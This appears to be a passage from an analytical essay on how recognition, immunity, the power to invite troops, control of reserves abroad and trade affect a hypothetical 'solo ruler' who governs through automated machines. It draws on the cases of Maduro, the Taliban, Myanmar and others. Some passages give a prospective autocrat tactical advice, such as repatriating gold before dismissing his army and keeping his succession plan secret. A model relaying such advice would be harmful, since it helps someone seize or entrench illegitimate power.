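The protection can be very valuable to an autocrat. In 2022 the fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist murdered by Saudi agents, was suing Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in Washington. That September the king made him prime minister. The US government then told the court that he was immune as a head of government, and the judge dismissed the claim against him but expressed some unease about the timing of the appointment.

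Recognition matters in court because judges have to decide who holds the office of head of state, which carries immunity. French investigating judges issued a warrant in 2023 for Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, over chemical attacks. France's chief prosecutor suggested that Assad had no immunity, since France had stopped recognising him as Syria's legitimate leader in 2012. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025, holding that a serving head of state is immune. Assad had lost power by then, so investigators could seek a new warrant.

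American courts tend to defer to the president and his cabinet. Manuel Noriega commanded Panama's military and controlled the country through a series of presidents. Washington continued to recognise one of them, Eric Delvalle, after Noriega forced him out in 1988. American troops invaded in December 1989, captured Noriega and took him to Miami to face drug-trafficking charges. In 1990 a federal judge rejected his claim to immunity despite his actual power over Panama, partly because he had never officially been president. The appeals court later added that Panama had never sought immunity for him (The Daily Record, *Venezuela's Maduro to test US courts' reluctance to apply international law*, 2026).

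Nicolás Maduro has a stronger claim than Noriega because he held the title of president. American forces seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York, where he has pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges. According to LBC's *Venezuela's Nicolas Maduro urges US judge to dismiss charges*, his lawyer, Barry Pollack, argues that Washington does not deny that Maduro was head of state and disputes only that he held the position legitimately after 2019. Pollack also finds it incongruous that Washington recognises Delcy Rodríguez, who has run Venezuela since the raid, when Maduro had appointed her as his vice president.

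The defence filed a longer memorandum in November. According to *US Judge Seals Parts of President Maduro's Sovereign Immunity Filing*, in the openly pro-Maduro Orinoco Tribune, it also argued that the UN General Assembly had accepted his government's credentials at every session since 2019, and that American officials had continued to deal with him directly, including in a 2025 phone call with Donald Trump.

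In their reply of 30 November, prosecutors argue that the courts should defer to the executive's decision that Maduro is not immune, and they point out that Venezuela has not claimed immunity for him. They have also added a charge of conspiring to commit torture, and say that torture cannot be an official act if the state never authorised it (The Rio Times, *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity*, 2026).

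No judge had ruled on Maduro's immunity claim by 1 December 2026. The court last refused to dismiss the charges in March, over a separate complaint that American sanctions were unfairly stopping Venezuela from paying his lawyers. Daily Sabah's *US court presses on with Maduro case, raises fair trial concerns* (2026) reports that the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, still seemed receptive to the complaint. Hellerstein died in October, and his successor, Judge Analisa Torres, set oral argument on immunity for 17 December. If the claim fails, Maduro's trial is due to start in June 2027. Diario Las Américas' *30 minutos, el tiempo que tendrán en total los abogados de Maduro* points out that even if he wins, he might not be freed at once, because prosecutors could appeal.

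The prosecutors seem more likely to win under American precedent, and the six experts Reuters consulted for the report in The Daily Record said that earlier cases were unfavourable to Maduro. His position is better in international law. Hasar argues that one state's refusal to recognise a government cannot cancel the immunity owed to the state that government heads, and that acting as if it can is likely to be unlawful intervention. But American judges have consistently held that they can try a defendant whom agents brought to the country illegally, so Maduro may not be released even if he is right about international law.

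If Torres rules for the prosecutors, a travelling ruler will most need recognition from whichever country might arrest him, and recognition from other governments will not replace it. Immunity belongs to the state, which can waive it or fail to claim it. Rodríguez's government at first demanded Maduro's return, then fell silent as its cooperation with Washington grew. A solo ruler jailed abroad might have no colleagues at home to claim immunity for him, and whoever took control of his machines would have good reason not to.

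### The International Criminal Court

Immunity does not protect anyone before the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. Article 27 of the Rome Statute provides that official position exempts nobody. In 2019 the court's appeals judges ruled in a case about Omar al-Bashir, who had recently been deposed as president of Sudan. They held that customary law also gives heads of state no immunity before an international court, so Jordan should have arrested him when he visited in 2017. Some states and scholars reject that reasoning for countries that never joined the court.

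On 8 July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, and their chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both had committed the crime against humanity of persecution against girls, women and people who did not conform to the Taliban's policy on gender. The charges cover August 2021 to at least January 2025. Russia had recognised the Taliban government five days before the warrants, but this made no legal difference. The court had jurisdiction because the fallen republic had joined the Rome Statute and Afghanistan was still a party.

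An unrecognised ruler whose state has joined the International Criminal Court therefore cannot easily withdraw it, but he can still be tried there for what he does while in power. He would be safer if the state had never joined, unless the Security Council referred the situation to the court or someone accepted its jurisdiction on the state's behalf. Myanmar's National Unity Government tried to accept jurisdiction in 2021, with a declaration reaching back to 2002. The declaration's validity depends on who counts as Myanmar's government, a question the General Assembly has kept postponing.

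The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although the court had issued a warrant for him in March 2023. The Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, who is also wanted by the court, rarely leaves Kandahar. A warrant mostly restricts travel, and the Taliban can cope with that because other members of the movement can go abroad instead. A solo ruler would have few people to send, or none. He would also find it harder than most leaders to blame his subordinates, since prosecutors could argue that what his machines did on his instructions was his own act.

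### Who may invite foreign troops?

A state may send troops into another country if that country's government agrees. Traditionally, a government must have effective control of the country to give this consent, and a rebel group's invitation does not count. Since the 1990s, however, states have several times accepted an invitation from a president who controlled almost nothing.

Soldiers overthrew Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, the elected president of Sierra Leone, in May 1997. He fled to Guinea and appealed to Nigeria for help. In February 1998 a mainly Nigerian force acting for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, drove the junta out of the capital, and Kabbah returned the next month. The Security Council had not authorised the attack, but it welcomed the result. Both the Council and African regional bodies had earlier condemned the coup and imposed sanctions on the junta.

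In March 2015, Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, asked for intervention against the Houthi movement, which had taken the capital and was closing in on Aden, where he had taken refuge. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing within days. The Security Council had again not authorised force, but in April it reaffirmed its support for Hadi's legitimacy and noted his request. Most states accepted his right to invite the coalition, even though his democratic claim was weaker than Kabbah's. He had been the only candidate in the 2012 election, and his term had already been extended.

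Russia relied on a similar argument in Ukraine. President Viktor Yanukovych, who had won a free election in 2010, fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protest. Parliament voted to remove him with 328 votes, ten short of the 338 required for impeachment. On 3 March Russia's ambassador showed the Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych asked Putin to send troops. By then Russian forces were already taking over Crimea. Most states and scholars regarded the intervention as illegal.

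Like Kabbah, Yanukovych was an elected president who did not control his country but had an arguable constitutional claim to office. The most important difference seems to be that Kabbah and Hadi had broad international support as the lawful president, while Yanukovych had little beyond Russia's. Ukraine's constitution also gave parliament the power to admit foreign troops, so even an undisputed president could not have invited them by letter. These cases suggest that whoever controls the country may invite foreign troops unless states broadly agree that someone else is the government, and that one friendly state's support is not enough.

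This means that the more governments support an ousted president abroad, the more dangerous he is to a solo ruler who has seized power. Talmon counted some seventy-five authorities in exile that had claimed to be governments since the start of the twentieth century, and states had recognised more than half of them. If enough states recognised the ousted president, they could attack the ruler's forces and call it assistance to the government. The same rule could also deprive the ruler of help, because if he invited an ally's troops in without being widely accepted as the government, other states could treat their arrival as an invasion.

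A government needs the same standing to send foreign troops away. After soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023, the junta told France to withdraw its ambassador and its troops. France refused, saying its troops were there with the consent of the legitimate authorities, meaning Bazoum. Hasar thinks such a refusal is probably unlawful, because he still treats effective control as the test of government. France withdrew its ambassador that September and its last soldiers in December. The junta never won the legal argument, but it controlled the country around the French bases, and France was not willing to fight to stay. A solo ruler with a strong automated army could expect most unwanted garrisons to leave for the same reason.

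### Protection against attack

A country is still legally protected from attack if its ruler loses the right to invite or refuse troops. The UN Charter forbids force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, whoever governs it. On 30 August 2021, two weeks after the Taliban took Kabul, the Security Council reaffirmed its commitment to Afghanistan's sovereignty and territorial integrity, although no country recognised the new rulers. A foreign government that refused to recognise a solo ruler would still need his state's valid consent, a Security Council mandate or a claim of self-defence to use force there lawfully.

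A ruler's legal protection against attack is weak where a rival can consent to foreign intervention, because that consent can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. States do not accept every such claim. The United States justified its 1989 invasion of Panama partly by citing the approval of Guillermo Endara, the apparent winner of an election that Manuel Noriega's government had annulled. Endara took the oath of office at an American base as the invasion began. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions, but Endara still became president and Noriega went to prison.

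The founder of a new state would have less protection. If most governments regarded his territory as part of the country it had left, that country could send its army in and call it domestic policing. It could also invite allies to help, and he could not rely on a recognised border to keep them out.

These protections matter to every ruler, but losing them does not usually end a government. When American forces captured Maduro, Venezuela's supreme court entrusted the presidency to Rodríguez, and people who had served him kept running the ministries and barracks. The Taliban would also survive the arrest of Akhundzada, as they survived the death of Mullah Omar. A movement or ruling party has other people who can give orders and negotiate, and a foreign power that seizes the leader still has to deal with them.

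Capturing a solo ruler might end his government, as his death might. The machines could keep following his last orders, which might include retaliation. His captors might also force him to hand over control of the machines, and would then hold the country without defeating its army. An enemy could therefore gain far more by seizing him than by seizing an ordinary president, though the risk of retaliation might deter some enemies.

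A solo ruler would depend more than other rulers on the rules that forbid a raid to capture him and protect him abroad. Those rules restrain some governments, but they did not prevent the capture of Maduro, whose envoys held Venezuela's UN seat that day. A prudent solo ruler would stay at home behind his own defences and keep a succession plan secret. He would still want recognition from the few states strong enough to reach him there.

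## Who controls a state's money abroad and can borrow in its name?

Most central banks keep part of their reserves in other countries, as deposits, bonds or gold, to pay for imports or support the currency. These reserves still belong to the state or its central bank after a change of government. But a deposit in New York is a debt owed by a bank there, which pays only when someone with authority over the account tells it to. A solo ruler's machines could occupy his own central bank within hours, but foreign banks would then have to decide whether to take orders from the people he put in charge of it.

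### Whose instructions a bank follows

A bank that receives orders from two rival boards may have to pay twice if it follows the wrong one. It is safest for the bank to pay nobody until a court or its own government decides who can act for the customer. In the United States, section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act protects the Federal Reserve from this risk. A foreign state's accredited envoy can name the person who controls an account, and once the Secretary of State accepts the name, nobody can sue the bank for following that person's orders. In January 2019 the US government used this procedure to give Juan Guaidó authority over some of Venezuela's accounts, having just recognised him as the country's interim president.

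Money can also be stuck for reasons other than recognition. A sanctions order may forbid the bank to move it, or the bank may decline to move it for fear of breaking money-laundering rules. A ruler who wins recognition may therefore still be unable to use the account.

### Two boards and one pile of gold

Venezuela deposited 31 tons of gold bars at the Bank of England in 2008, according to Padinger's *Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold* (2026). In 2018, before Britain recognised Guaidó, the Bank declined a request to withdraw part of the gold, citing money-laundering rules, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say* notes that several news agencies attributed the refusal to a request from Washington. The Bank would not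 comment on a customer's affairs.

On 4 February 2019 Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president until Venezuela could hold credible elections. Nicolás Maduro still ran the country and had appointed a board to run its central bank. Guaidó appointed another, and each board claimed the sole right to give instructions about the bank's gold, then worth about $1.95 billion. The boards also disputed roughly $120 million that Deutsche Bank owed on a gold swap and had paid to court-appointed receivers, according to the judgment reproduced in vLex's *The "Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela*.

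The first judge held that Britain had recognised Guaidó and that this decided the question. The Court of Appeal thought the government might have recognised Guaidó as the rightful president while implicitly accepting that Maduro in fact held some or all of a president's powers, and it wanted the Foreign Office to answer more questions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in December 2021. Its summary of the case, *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), sets out the "one voice" principle, under which British courts treat the government's statement about who is a foreign head of state as conclusive. Because the government had clearly named Guaidó, English courts could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose.

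Under this principle, evidence of control is irrelevant once the British government has said whom it recognizes. Taft could ask who actually governed Costa Rica, but an English judge could not do the same for Venezuela, even if Maduro had shown that every official and soldier there obeyed him.

Maduro's side also argued that Guaidó had broken Venezuelan law when he appointed his board. The judges would not examine this, because English courts do not question what a foreign state's executive does on its own territory, and they treated Guaidó as the executive. Foreign court rulings are an exception to that rule, and Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had ruled that the law behind the appointments was void. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the Tribunal's rulings counted, but warned that they could not count if they rested on the view that Guaidó was not president.

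*What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023) covers the next stage of the dispute. In 2022 a judge refused to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings, and Maduro's board appealed. Before the hearing, the opposition's assembly abolished the interim presidency but kept Guaidó's central bank board in office. Britain accepted the vote and stopped recognising Guaidó from 5 January 2023. Maduro's lawyers argued that the courts no longer had any statement to follow. In June 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that all that mattered was whom Britain had recognised when Guaidó made the appointments. Guaidó's board therefore kept its standing, but neither board had got the gold out of the vault.

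### Why the gold stayed after Maduro fell

From 2023 Britain recognised neither Maduro nor Guaidó as Venezuela's president. Claypoole and colleagues thought the courts would probably have to apply the test from the Somali rice case, which gives weight to actual control. That test would have helped Maduro more than the one-voice principle did.

Two days after American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the Commons that the Bank of England had based its decision to withhold Venezuela's gold on non-recognition. She added that Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan regime (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her explanation fits the years since 2019 but not the Bank's refusal in 2018. British sanctions are an unlikely cause, since Cooper also said that they targeted individuals and not sectors of the economy (Hansard, 2026).

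Maduro's successor, Delcy Rodríguez, needed the money more urgently after two earthquakes in June. In August her government and part of the opposition agreed to work together to recover the gold. By September they were close to a deal to move it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to finanzen.at's *Venezuela's $4B gold stash closer to leaving London* (2026). Her government would gain legal control and might borrow against the gold, but could not sell it immediately. An opposition figure said its use would be "supervised and restricted".

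Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela & UK Upgrade Diplomatic Relations (+Seized Gold)* reports that Britain and Venezuela agreed in the same month to exchange ambassadors, though Britain did not change its view of Venezuela's 2024 election. Exchanging ambassadors would normally imply recognition, but the Bank of England said that the parties would have to go to court, and that it could act only after a British court had decided who had authority over the account. The Foreign Office said that it was not a party to the case. Better relations had improved Rodríguez's position, but she still had no court order that the Bank could follow.

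A fourth round of talks between the Venezuelan sides ended on 23 November with almost no progress. Four days later the ruling party announced that a senior British official would visit Caracas and that three negotiators from each side would then travel to London, according to Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026). The gold was still in the vault, and a rise in its price had made it worth up to $4 billion. Venezuela still owned it but had been unable to use it through seven years of economic crisis.

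Recognition had a faster but only partial effect in the United States. Washington's recognition of Rodríguez let her government replace most of the lawyers acting for Venezuela and its state oil company, PDVSA, in American courts. Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) describes the largest asset at stake, PDVSA's holding in the American refiner CITGO. Recognition did not cancel the claims of the creditors trying to force the sale of that holding, and the sale still needs a licence from the US Treasury's sanctions office.

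### Afghanistan's reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had more than $9 billion abroad, about $7 billion of it in New York. The United States cut off access within days. The New York Fed had two separate reasons not to follow the Taliban's instructions. The United States recognised no government in Kabul, and it already had sanctions on the Taliban.

In February 2022 President Biden formally blocked the Afghan central bank's assets in the United States and set aside about $3.5 billion of them to help Afghans. The rest would stay in New York while families of people killed on 11 September 2001 pursued it in court. In September 2022 the $3.5 billion went to a new Swiss foundation, the Fund for the Afghan People, which banks with the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its first trustees were two Afghan economists, an American official and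 a Swiss official. By early 2025 interest had brought the fund's holdings close to $4 billion, and it had spent none of that in Afghanistan.

Washington's conditions for returning the money were that the central bank show it was independent of political interference, install adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist finance, and accept an outside monitor. A solo ruler could buy good software for detecting money laundering, but he would struggle to show that any institution in his country was independent of him.

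The families had won judgments against the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda. An American law lets victims of terrorism collect from a terrorist group's blocked assets, and the families argued that the central bank's money belonged to the Taliban because the Taliban now controlled the bank. In February 2023 George Daniels, a federal judge in New York, refused to give them the money. He held that a foreign state's central bank had immunity and that a court could not treat the Taliban as Afghanistan's government when the president had not. Non-recognition, which had kept the reserves from the Taliban, therefore also helped to keep them from the Taliban's creditors. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025.

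Many foreign banks also would not handle Afghan payments, because the possible profit was small and a mistake could mean a large fine. This continued even after the US Treasury issued a broad licence in February 2022 that allowed most dealings with Afghan government bodies, including the central bank. The United Nations flew in dollar banknotes to pay for its aid work. Russia's recognition of the Taliban in 2025 could not solve these problems, because the dollars were subject to American law and the banks feared American regulators.

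Myanmar's generals ran into several of these obstacles within a week of their coup in February 2021. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that March that, three days after the coup, someone tried to move about $1 billion out of the central bank's account at the New York Fed. They said the Fed's routine safeguards stopped the transfer first, and American officials then delayed it until a presidential order gave them the power to block the money indefinitely.

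### How the Fund and the World Bank choose

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and creates special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for dollars or other major currencies. When a government's status is in doubt, the Fund follows the view of its member countries, in practice those that hold most of the votes, instead of making its own judgment. Votes depend largely on each country's financial contribution, so the United States, with about a sixth of the votes, has far more influence in the Fund than in the UN General Assembly.

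In August 2021, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was five days from distributing $650 billion in special drawing rights when it announced that Afghanistan could not use its share of more than $400 million. The IMF's reason was that the international community had not made clear whether it recognised a government there. In 2009, the IMF refused to let Honduras's post-coup authorities use about $160 million, after most of its members preferred to deal with the ousted president. The IMF did not need a sanctions order in either case.

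The International Monetary Fund (IMF) stopped dealing with Venezuela in 2019 because its members disagreed about who the country's president was. Venezuela therefore could not use its share of the IMF's 2021 distribution of reserve assets, worth about $5 billion. The IMF resumed dealings in April 2026, and Padinger reports that in July Venezuela obtained $346 million of its own reserves for reconstruction. The same government was still waiting for its gold in London, because the English courts decide separately from the IMF's members.

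Recognition by the Fund's members gives a ruler access to the reserves his state already holds there, but the Fund's board must approve any new loan, normally after agreeing on economic policies and judging that the country can repay. A ruler can also end up with money lent before he took power, even if he is not recognized. The Fund paid Myanmar about $350 million in emergency pandemic finance days before the 2021 coup and had no way to get it back from the generals.

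The World Bank has a written policy on de facto governments, which it defines as those that come to power, or stay in power, by means their country's constitution does not provide for. Before making new loans, the Bank considers whether such a government controls the country, whether it accepts the state's past obligations, and how many countries, particularly neighbours, have recognised it or dealt with it. The government should also be reasonably stable and have a reasonable degree of public acceptance. A solo ruler could probably demonstrate control and stability. Public acceptance would be harder to show if people were too afraid to answer surveys honestly, though the Bank has lent to many autocracies.

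The Bank can also help a country without paying its rulers. It stopped its payments to Afghanistan in August 2021 and later sent donors' money to United Nations agencies that ran health, education and food programmes there. This relieves the ruler of some costs but gives him no control over the account.

### Pogge on borrowing and selling in a country's name

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that the world is much too generous to people who seize power. He says outsiders grant two privileges to any group with enough force to rule a country. The *borrowing privilege* lets the group take out loans in the country's name, which later governments must repay or lose their own credit. The *resource privilege* lets it sell the country's oil or minerals and make the buyer their legal owner. Pogge contrasts this with a gang that overpowers the guards at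 a warehouse, which can sell the goods but cannot make the buyer their legal owner.

He thinks these privileges do harm because they let a dictator buy weapons and leave his victims with the debts. They also make a coup more attractive, especially in countries with a lot to sell. A solo ruler could spend the proceeds on machines instead of sharing them with generals, so he would gain even more from seizing power.

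The Venezuelan cases only partly support Pogge's argument. In October 2026 an American appeals court upheld bonds that PDVSA had issued in 2016, under Maduro, and secured with its stake in CITGO. That pledge binds Venezuela whoever governs it. But Maduro could not use the gold in London after 2019, and the Taliban could not use the reserves in New York, although both ruled by force. Pogge seems right about the normal case, in which no powerful government withholds the privileges, but they are much less automatic than he suggests when one does.

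To remedy the borrowing privilege, Pogge proposed that democratic governments that fear a coup amend their constitutions. The amendment would say that only a government that rules constitutionally may borrow in the country's name, and that the country will not repay loans made to a usurper. A panel of respected jurists would decide which governments qualified. Pogge saw that a usurper who could not borrow would have little reason to keep paying the country's earlier debts, so lenders might charge the democratic government more from the start. He therefore proposed an international fund to make those payments if a usurper stopped.

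The proposal is less convincing once the threat has failed to keep a usurper from power, because the people he rules are then likely to suffer before he does. Afghanistan's economy shrank by about a fifth in 2021, when the country lost its reserves, its banking links and most foreign aid, but the Taliban stayed in power. Pogge could answer that the purpose is to deter the next coup, and that lenders who expect no repayment will not offer the money. That answer is reasonable for a plotter who needs credit to pay his soldiers, but weaker for one who already owns his army and may care less than a junta would if the public goes hungry.

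### An incumbent's accounts

An incumbent solo ruler starts with access to the state's money abroad and the ability to borrow in its name. Foreign banks already have his central bank's signatures on file, and no rival board is writing to them. The IMF would have no reason to consult its members about who governs. The World Bank's policy on governments that stay in power by unconstitutional means could cause him trouble if he suspended the constitution, but the Bank would first have to decide that the policy applied.

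Sanctions are the greater danger to a sole ruler. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though they still treated Vladimir Putin as Russia's president and nobody claimed to run a rival central bank.

An incumbent can protect the state's assets abroad before foreign governments learn his plans. Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, brought about 160 tonnes of Venezuelan gold home by early 2012, when nobody disputed his right to it. A solo ruler could also bring gold home, or move deposits to friendlier countries, in the months before he dismissed his army, and banks would treat the transfers as a central bank's ordinary business. Myanmar's generals, by contrast, ordered a similar transfer three days after their coup, when American officials were already watching.

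## How far can a ruler deal and trade with other states without recognition?

Companies can trade with a country whose government nobody recognises, and other governments can send envoys there and negotiate with whoever is in charge. The Taliban have relied on this since 2021. In November 2026, Russia was still the only country that had recognised them, according to Boston 25 News' *Russian delegation visits Afghanistan to discuss trade and investment with the Taliban* (2026). By then they had exchanged ambassadors with several other states, and Afghanistan was importing about $1 billion of goods a month.

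### Ambassadors without recognition

The Indian news agency IANS (2026), drawing on the Afghan broadcaster Tolo News, listed the states that had accepted a Taliban ambassador and those whose own ambassadors had presented credentials, or copies of them, in Kabul.

| State | Accepted a Taliban ambassador | Its ambassador presented credentials in Kabul | Formally recognised the Taliban |
|---|---|---|---|
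| China | January 2024 | September 2023 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2024 | November 2025 | No |
| Uzbekistan | October 2024 | November 2024 | No |
| Russia | July 2025 | Not listed (its embassy had stayed open) | July 2025 |
| Qatar | No | December 2025 | No |
| Belarus | No | November 2026 | No |

The entries for China, the Emirates and Uzbekistan are legally awkward because accepting an ambassador normally implies recognition. *History and the Recognition of the Taliban* (Anderson 2021) lists exchanging ambassadors' credentials and signing a bilateral treaty as the main ways to recognise a government without announcing it. By that standard, China recognised the Taliban in January 2024, when Xi Jinping received their ambassador's credentials. Some analysts and former diplomats told VOA (2024) that this amounted to recognition, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman evaded the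 question.

Recognition also depends on a state's intent, and Just Security counts a government's own statements as evidence of that intent. China has probably accepted the Taliban as a government for dealings between the two countries. By saying nothing more, it has avoided a public commitment that the Taliban could cite to other governments.

A government that wants to avoid implying recognition can have its embassy run by a chargé d'affaires, who ranks below an ambassador, because a chargé needs no accreditation from the host government. Anderson describes how the United States kept its Kabul embassy open under a series of chargés for most of the 1980s, and later maintained that this had not meant accepting the regime there as Afghanistan's lawful government.

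Other states deal with the Taliban through diplomats based outside Afghanistan. IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) reports that Belarus, Nicaragua and Norway have appointed non-resident ambassadors, while the United States and Spain run their embassies to Afghanistan from Doha. Former diplomats told Tolo News that a non-resident ambassador lets a state deal with the Taliban without recognising them. In law, where an ambassador lives should matter less than whether he presents credentials to the Taliban. Belarus's ambassador did, but Norway's and Nicaragua's are not listed among those who have.

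### What other governments wanted from the Taliban

Sixteen months after Russia recognised the Taliban, its decision had not led to the run of recognitions that some observers thought it might start. In August 2026 a UN spokesman said there was "no movement" among member states. The Taliban's spokesman blames American influence over countries in the region. That may be part of the reason, but those countries were also getting much of what they wanted without recognising the Taliban.

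Russia wanted the Taliban's help against Islamic State and the drug trade, and it wanted no NATO bases nearby. At talks in Moscow in October 2026, Boston 25 News reported, Russia's foreign minister praised the Taliban's efforts against both and called any NATO military infrastructure in Afghanistan "categorically unacceptable". Central Asian governments wanted trade routes to ports farther south, and their officials met in Kabul in April to discuss them. European governments wanted to deport Afghans. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties*, a Taliban delegation went to Brussels in June for talks with European Union officials and 15 member states, mainly about returning Afghans who had no right to stay. Germany deported 31 Afghan men the next month.

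Pakistan wanted the Afghan Taliban to stop sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacks Pakistan, but the Afghan Taliban have not done so. Since October 2025, Pakistan has bombed Afghan provinces and closed the border to trade. It can hardly object to the Afghan Taliban on principle, because it was one of only three countries to recognise their first government in the 1990s.

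A ruler can supply most of these things if he controls his territory. He can hunt down an armed group, destroy poppy fields, keep a road open and accept deportation flights. A solo ruler with a working automated army could probably do so more reliably than the Taliban, who have to keep their own commanders content.

A solo ruler would find the conditions for recognition harder to meet. An Afghan university lecturer quoted by IANS says the main ones are an inclusive government, respect for human rights and keeping the promises the Taliban made to the United States at Doha in 2020. A solo ruler could open girls' schools with one order, but he could not make his government inclusive without giving up some of his power.

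### What trade the Taliban have without recognition

In the ten months to January 2026, Afghanistan imported $11 billion of goods and exported $1.6 billion, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan Economic Monitor* (2026). India took 44 per cent of the exports, Pakistan 25 per cent and Uzbekistan 8 per cent. Iran supplied 31 per cent of the imports and the Emirates 18 per cent. Russia, the only supplier that had formally recognised Afghanistan's government, provided 4.4 per cent, so about 95 per cent of the imports came from countries that had not recognised it.

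Trade with several of these partners was growing each year. Afghan exports to India rose from $612 million in 2024 to $755 million in 2025, according to Afghan ministry figures in Outlook Business' *For Taliban-Run Afghanistan, India Pips Pakistan To Become The Biggest Export Destination*. Imports from Central Asia rose from $1.68 billion to $2.4 billion over the same period, according to the ministry's figures in Pajhwok's *Afghanistan records trade surge with Central Asian countries in 2025* (2026).

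Customs duties on this trade brought in about a quarter of the Taliban's domestic revenue in those ten months. The World Bank also lists income from passport fees, which depends on foreigners accepting the passports, and from charges for flying over the country, which depends on airlines paying them.

Russia is the only state that has recognised the Taliban, so its trade with Afghanistan is the obvious place to look for an effect of recognition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put that trade at a modest $323 million at the end of 2024, before recognition. In November 2026 the Afghan government quoted Alexei Overchuk, a Russian deputy prime minister, as saying that trade had more than doubled in the first eight months of the year, to over $349 million. This figure comes from the Taliban's account of what Overchuk said, not from published Russian statistics.

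The World Bank's figures are hard to reconcile with a doubling. Russia's 4.4 per cent of imports comes to about $480 million over the ten months to January 2026, or $48 million a month, while Overchuk's figure for 2026 comes to about $44 million a month. The sources may differ because only one records fuel that arrives through Central Asia as Russian. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the doubling is weak evidence.

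Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to recognition. Russia's Supreme Court had taken the Taliban off the country's list of terrorist organisations in April 2025, less than three months before recognition, and that alone would have made Russian firms less nervous. The Polish research centre OSW judged in *A 'new' opening* (2025) that recognition did not substantially change Russian policy. Meanwhile, Uzbekistan, which has not formally recognised the Taliban, sold Afghanistan goods worth $1.19 billion between January and September 2026, up 34 per cent on the year before, according to Ariana News' *Uzbekistan and Afghanistan seek to expand trade and regional export links* (2026).

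Russia's deputy prime minister came to Kabul that November with more than 70 businesspeople, after Russia had recognised the Taliban government. The Taliban asked him for investment in mines and factories, easier access to Russian markets and lower transport costs. Recognition had not settled these requests, which are ordinary for a poor country.

Economists have better data on embassies than on recognition. Andrew Rose compared exports from 22 large exporting countries to about 200 destinations in the early 2000s. Each additional consulate was associated with roughly 6 to 10 per cent more exports, after Rose allowed for distance, income and the possibility that countries open missions where they already trade. Opening an embassy had a larger effect than adding a consulate. If Rose is right, a ruler loses some trade when foreign missions close, but may avoid much of that loss if other states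 keep their missions open without recognising him. The study cannot confirm this, because nearly all of its exporters and destinations had governments that recognised each other.

### Which losses come from non-recognition?

Afghanistan's current account deficit, the gap between what the country pays to foreigners and what it receives from them, reached 36.1 per cent of national output in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan's economy shows resilience but living standards are falling* (2026). Foreign grants have helped to cover such gaps, but they are shrinking. According to a World Bank report quoted by Amu TV, diplomatic isolation and the lack of recognition restrict aid, investment and access to financial markets. Hürriyet Daily News reports that sanctions and the lack of wider recognition deter investors. Neither account separates the effects of these causes, which call for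 different remedies.

Even if every government recognised the Taliban but left sanctions in place, Taliban leaders on the UN Security Council's list would still have their assets frozen and need permission to travel, as their foreign minister did to visit India in October 2025. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, points out that states cooperating with the Taliban must still comply with UN sanctions. Russia could not lift the UN sanctions by recognising the government, because the Council has to vote on any change and Britain, France and the United States can each veto it. Many banks would also keep refusing Afghan payments for fear of American fines.

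If the sanctions ended but no other state recognised the Taliban, banks would probably handle more Afghan business and some mining companies would come. The Taliban would still lack the UN seat, control of the central bank's reserves and the ability to borrow from the International Monetary Fund on Afghanistan's behalf. Non-recognition therefore seems mainly to deny them official money and representation, while sanctions and cautious banks do more to restrict private trade.

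Some of the damage to Afghanistan's trade came from fighting and the closed border with Pakistan, which recognition by Pakistan would not have prevented. Pakistan's exports to Afghanistan fell by 56 per cent in the second half of 2025, from $506 million to $219 million, according to Afghanistan International's *Exports To Afghanistan Fall 56 Percent, Says Pakistan Central Bank* (2026). Afghan coal exports stopped almost entirely, and medicine became more expensive because importers had to use longer routes. The Taliban quickly found other routes. By June 2026, Central Asian routes carried 48 per cent of Afghanistan's imports and Iranian routes 46 per cent, according to World Bank data reported in Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Trade Shifts From Pakistan To Central Asia & Iran* (2026).

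Investors also face unreliable electricity and a largely informal economy. The Taliban's treatment of women has made donors less willing to pay, and recognising the government probably wouldn't change that.

Afghanistan's government has coped better than its population. The World Bank expects output per person to fall by 3.3 per cent in 2026, the third fall in a row, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan's economy projected to grow 3 pct in 2026, World Bank says* (2026). Much of the fall is due to population growth, as millions of Afghans have returned from Iran and Pakistan. But the government's domestic revenue rose by 10.2 per cent in the first half of the year. A ruler who taxes imports and does not need his people's goodwill can apparently do reasonably well while they get poorer.

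### Myanmar after the election

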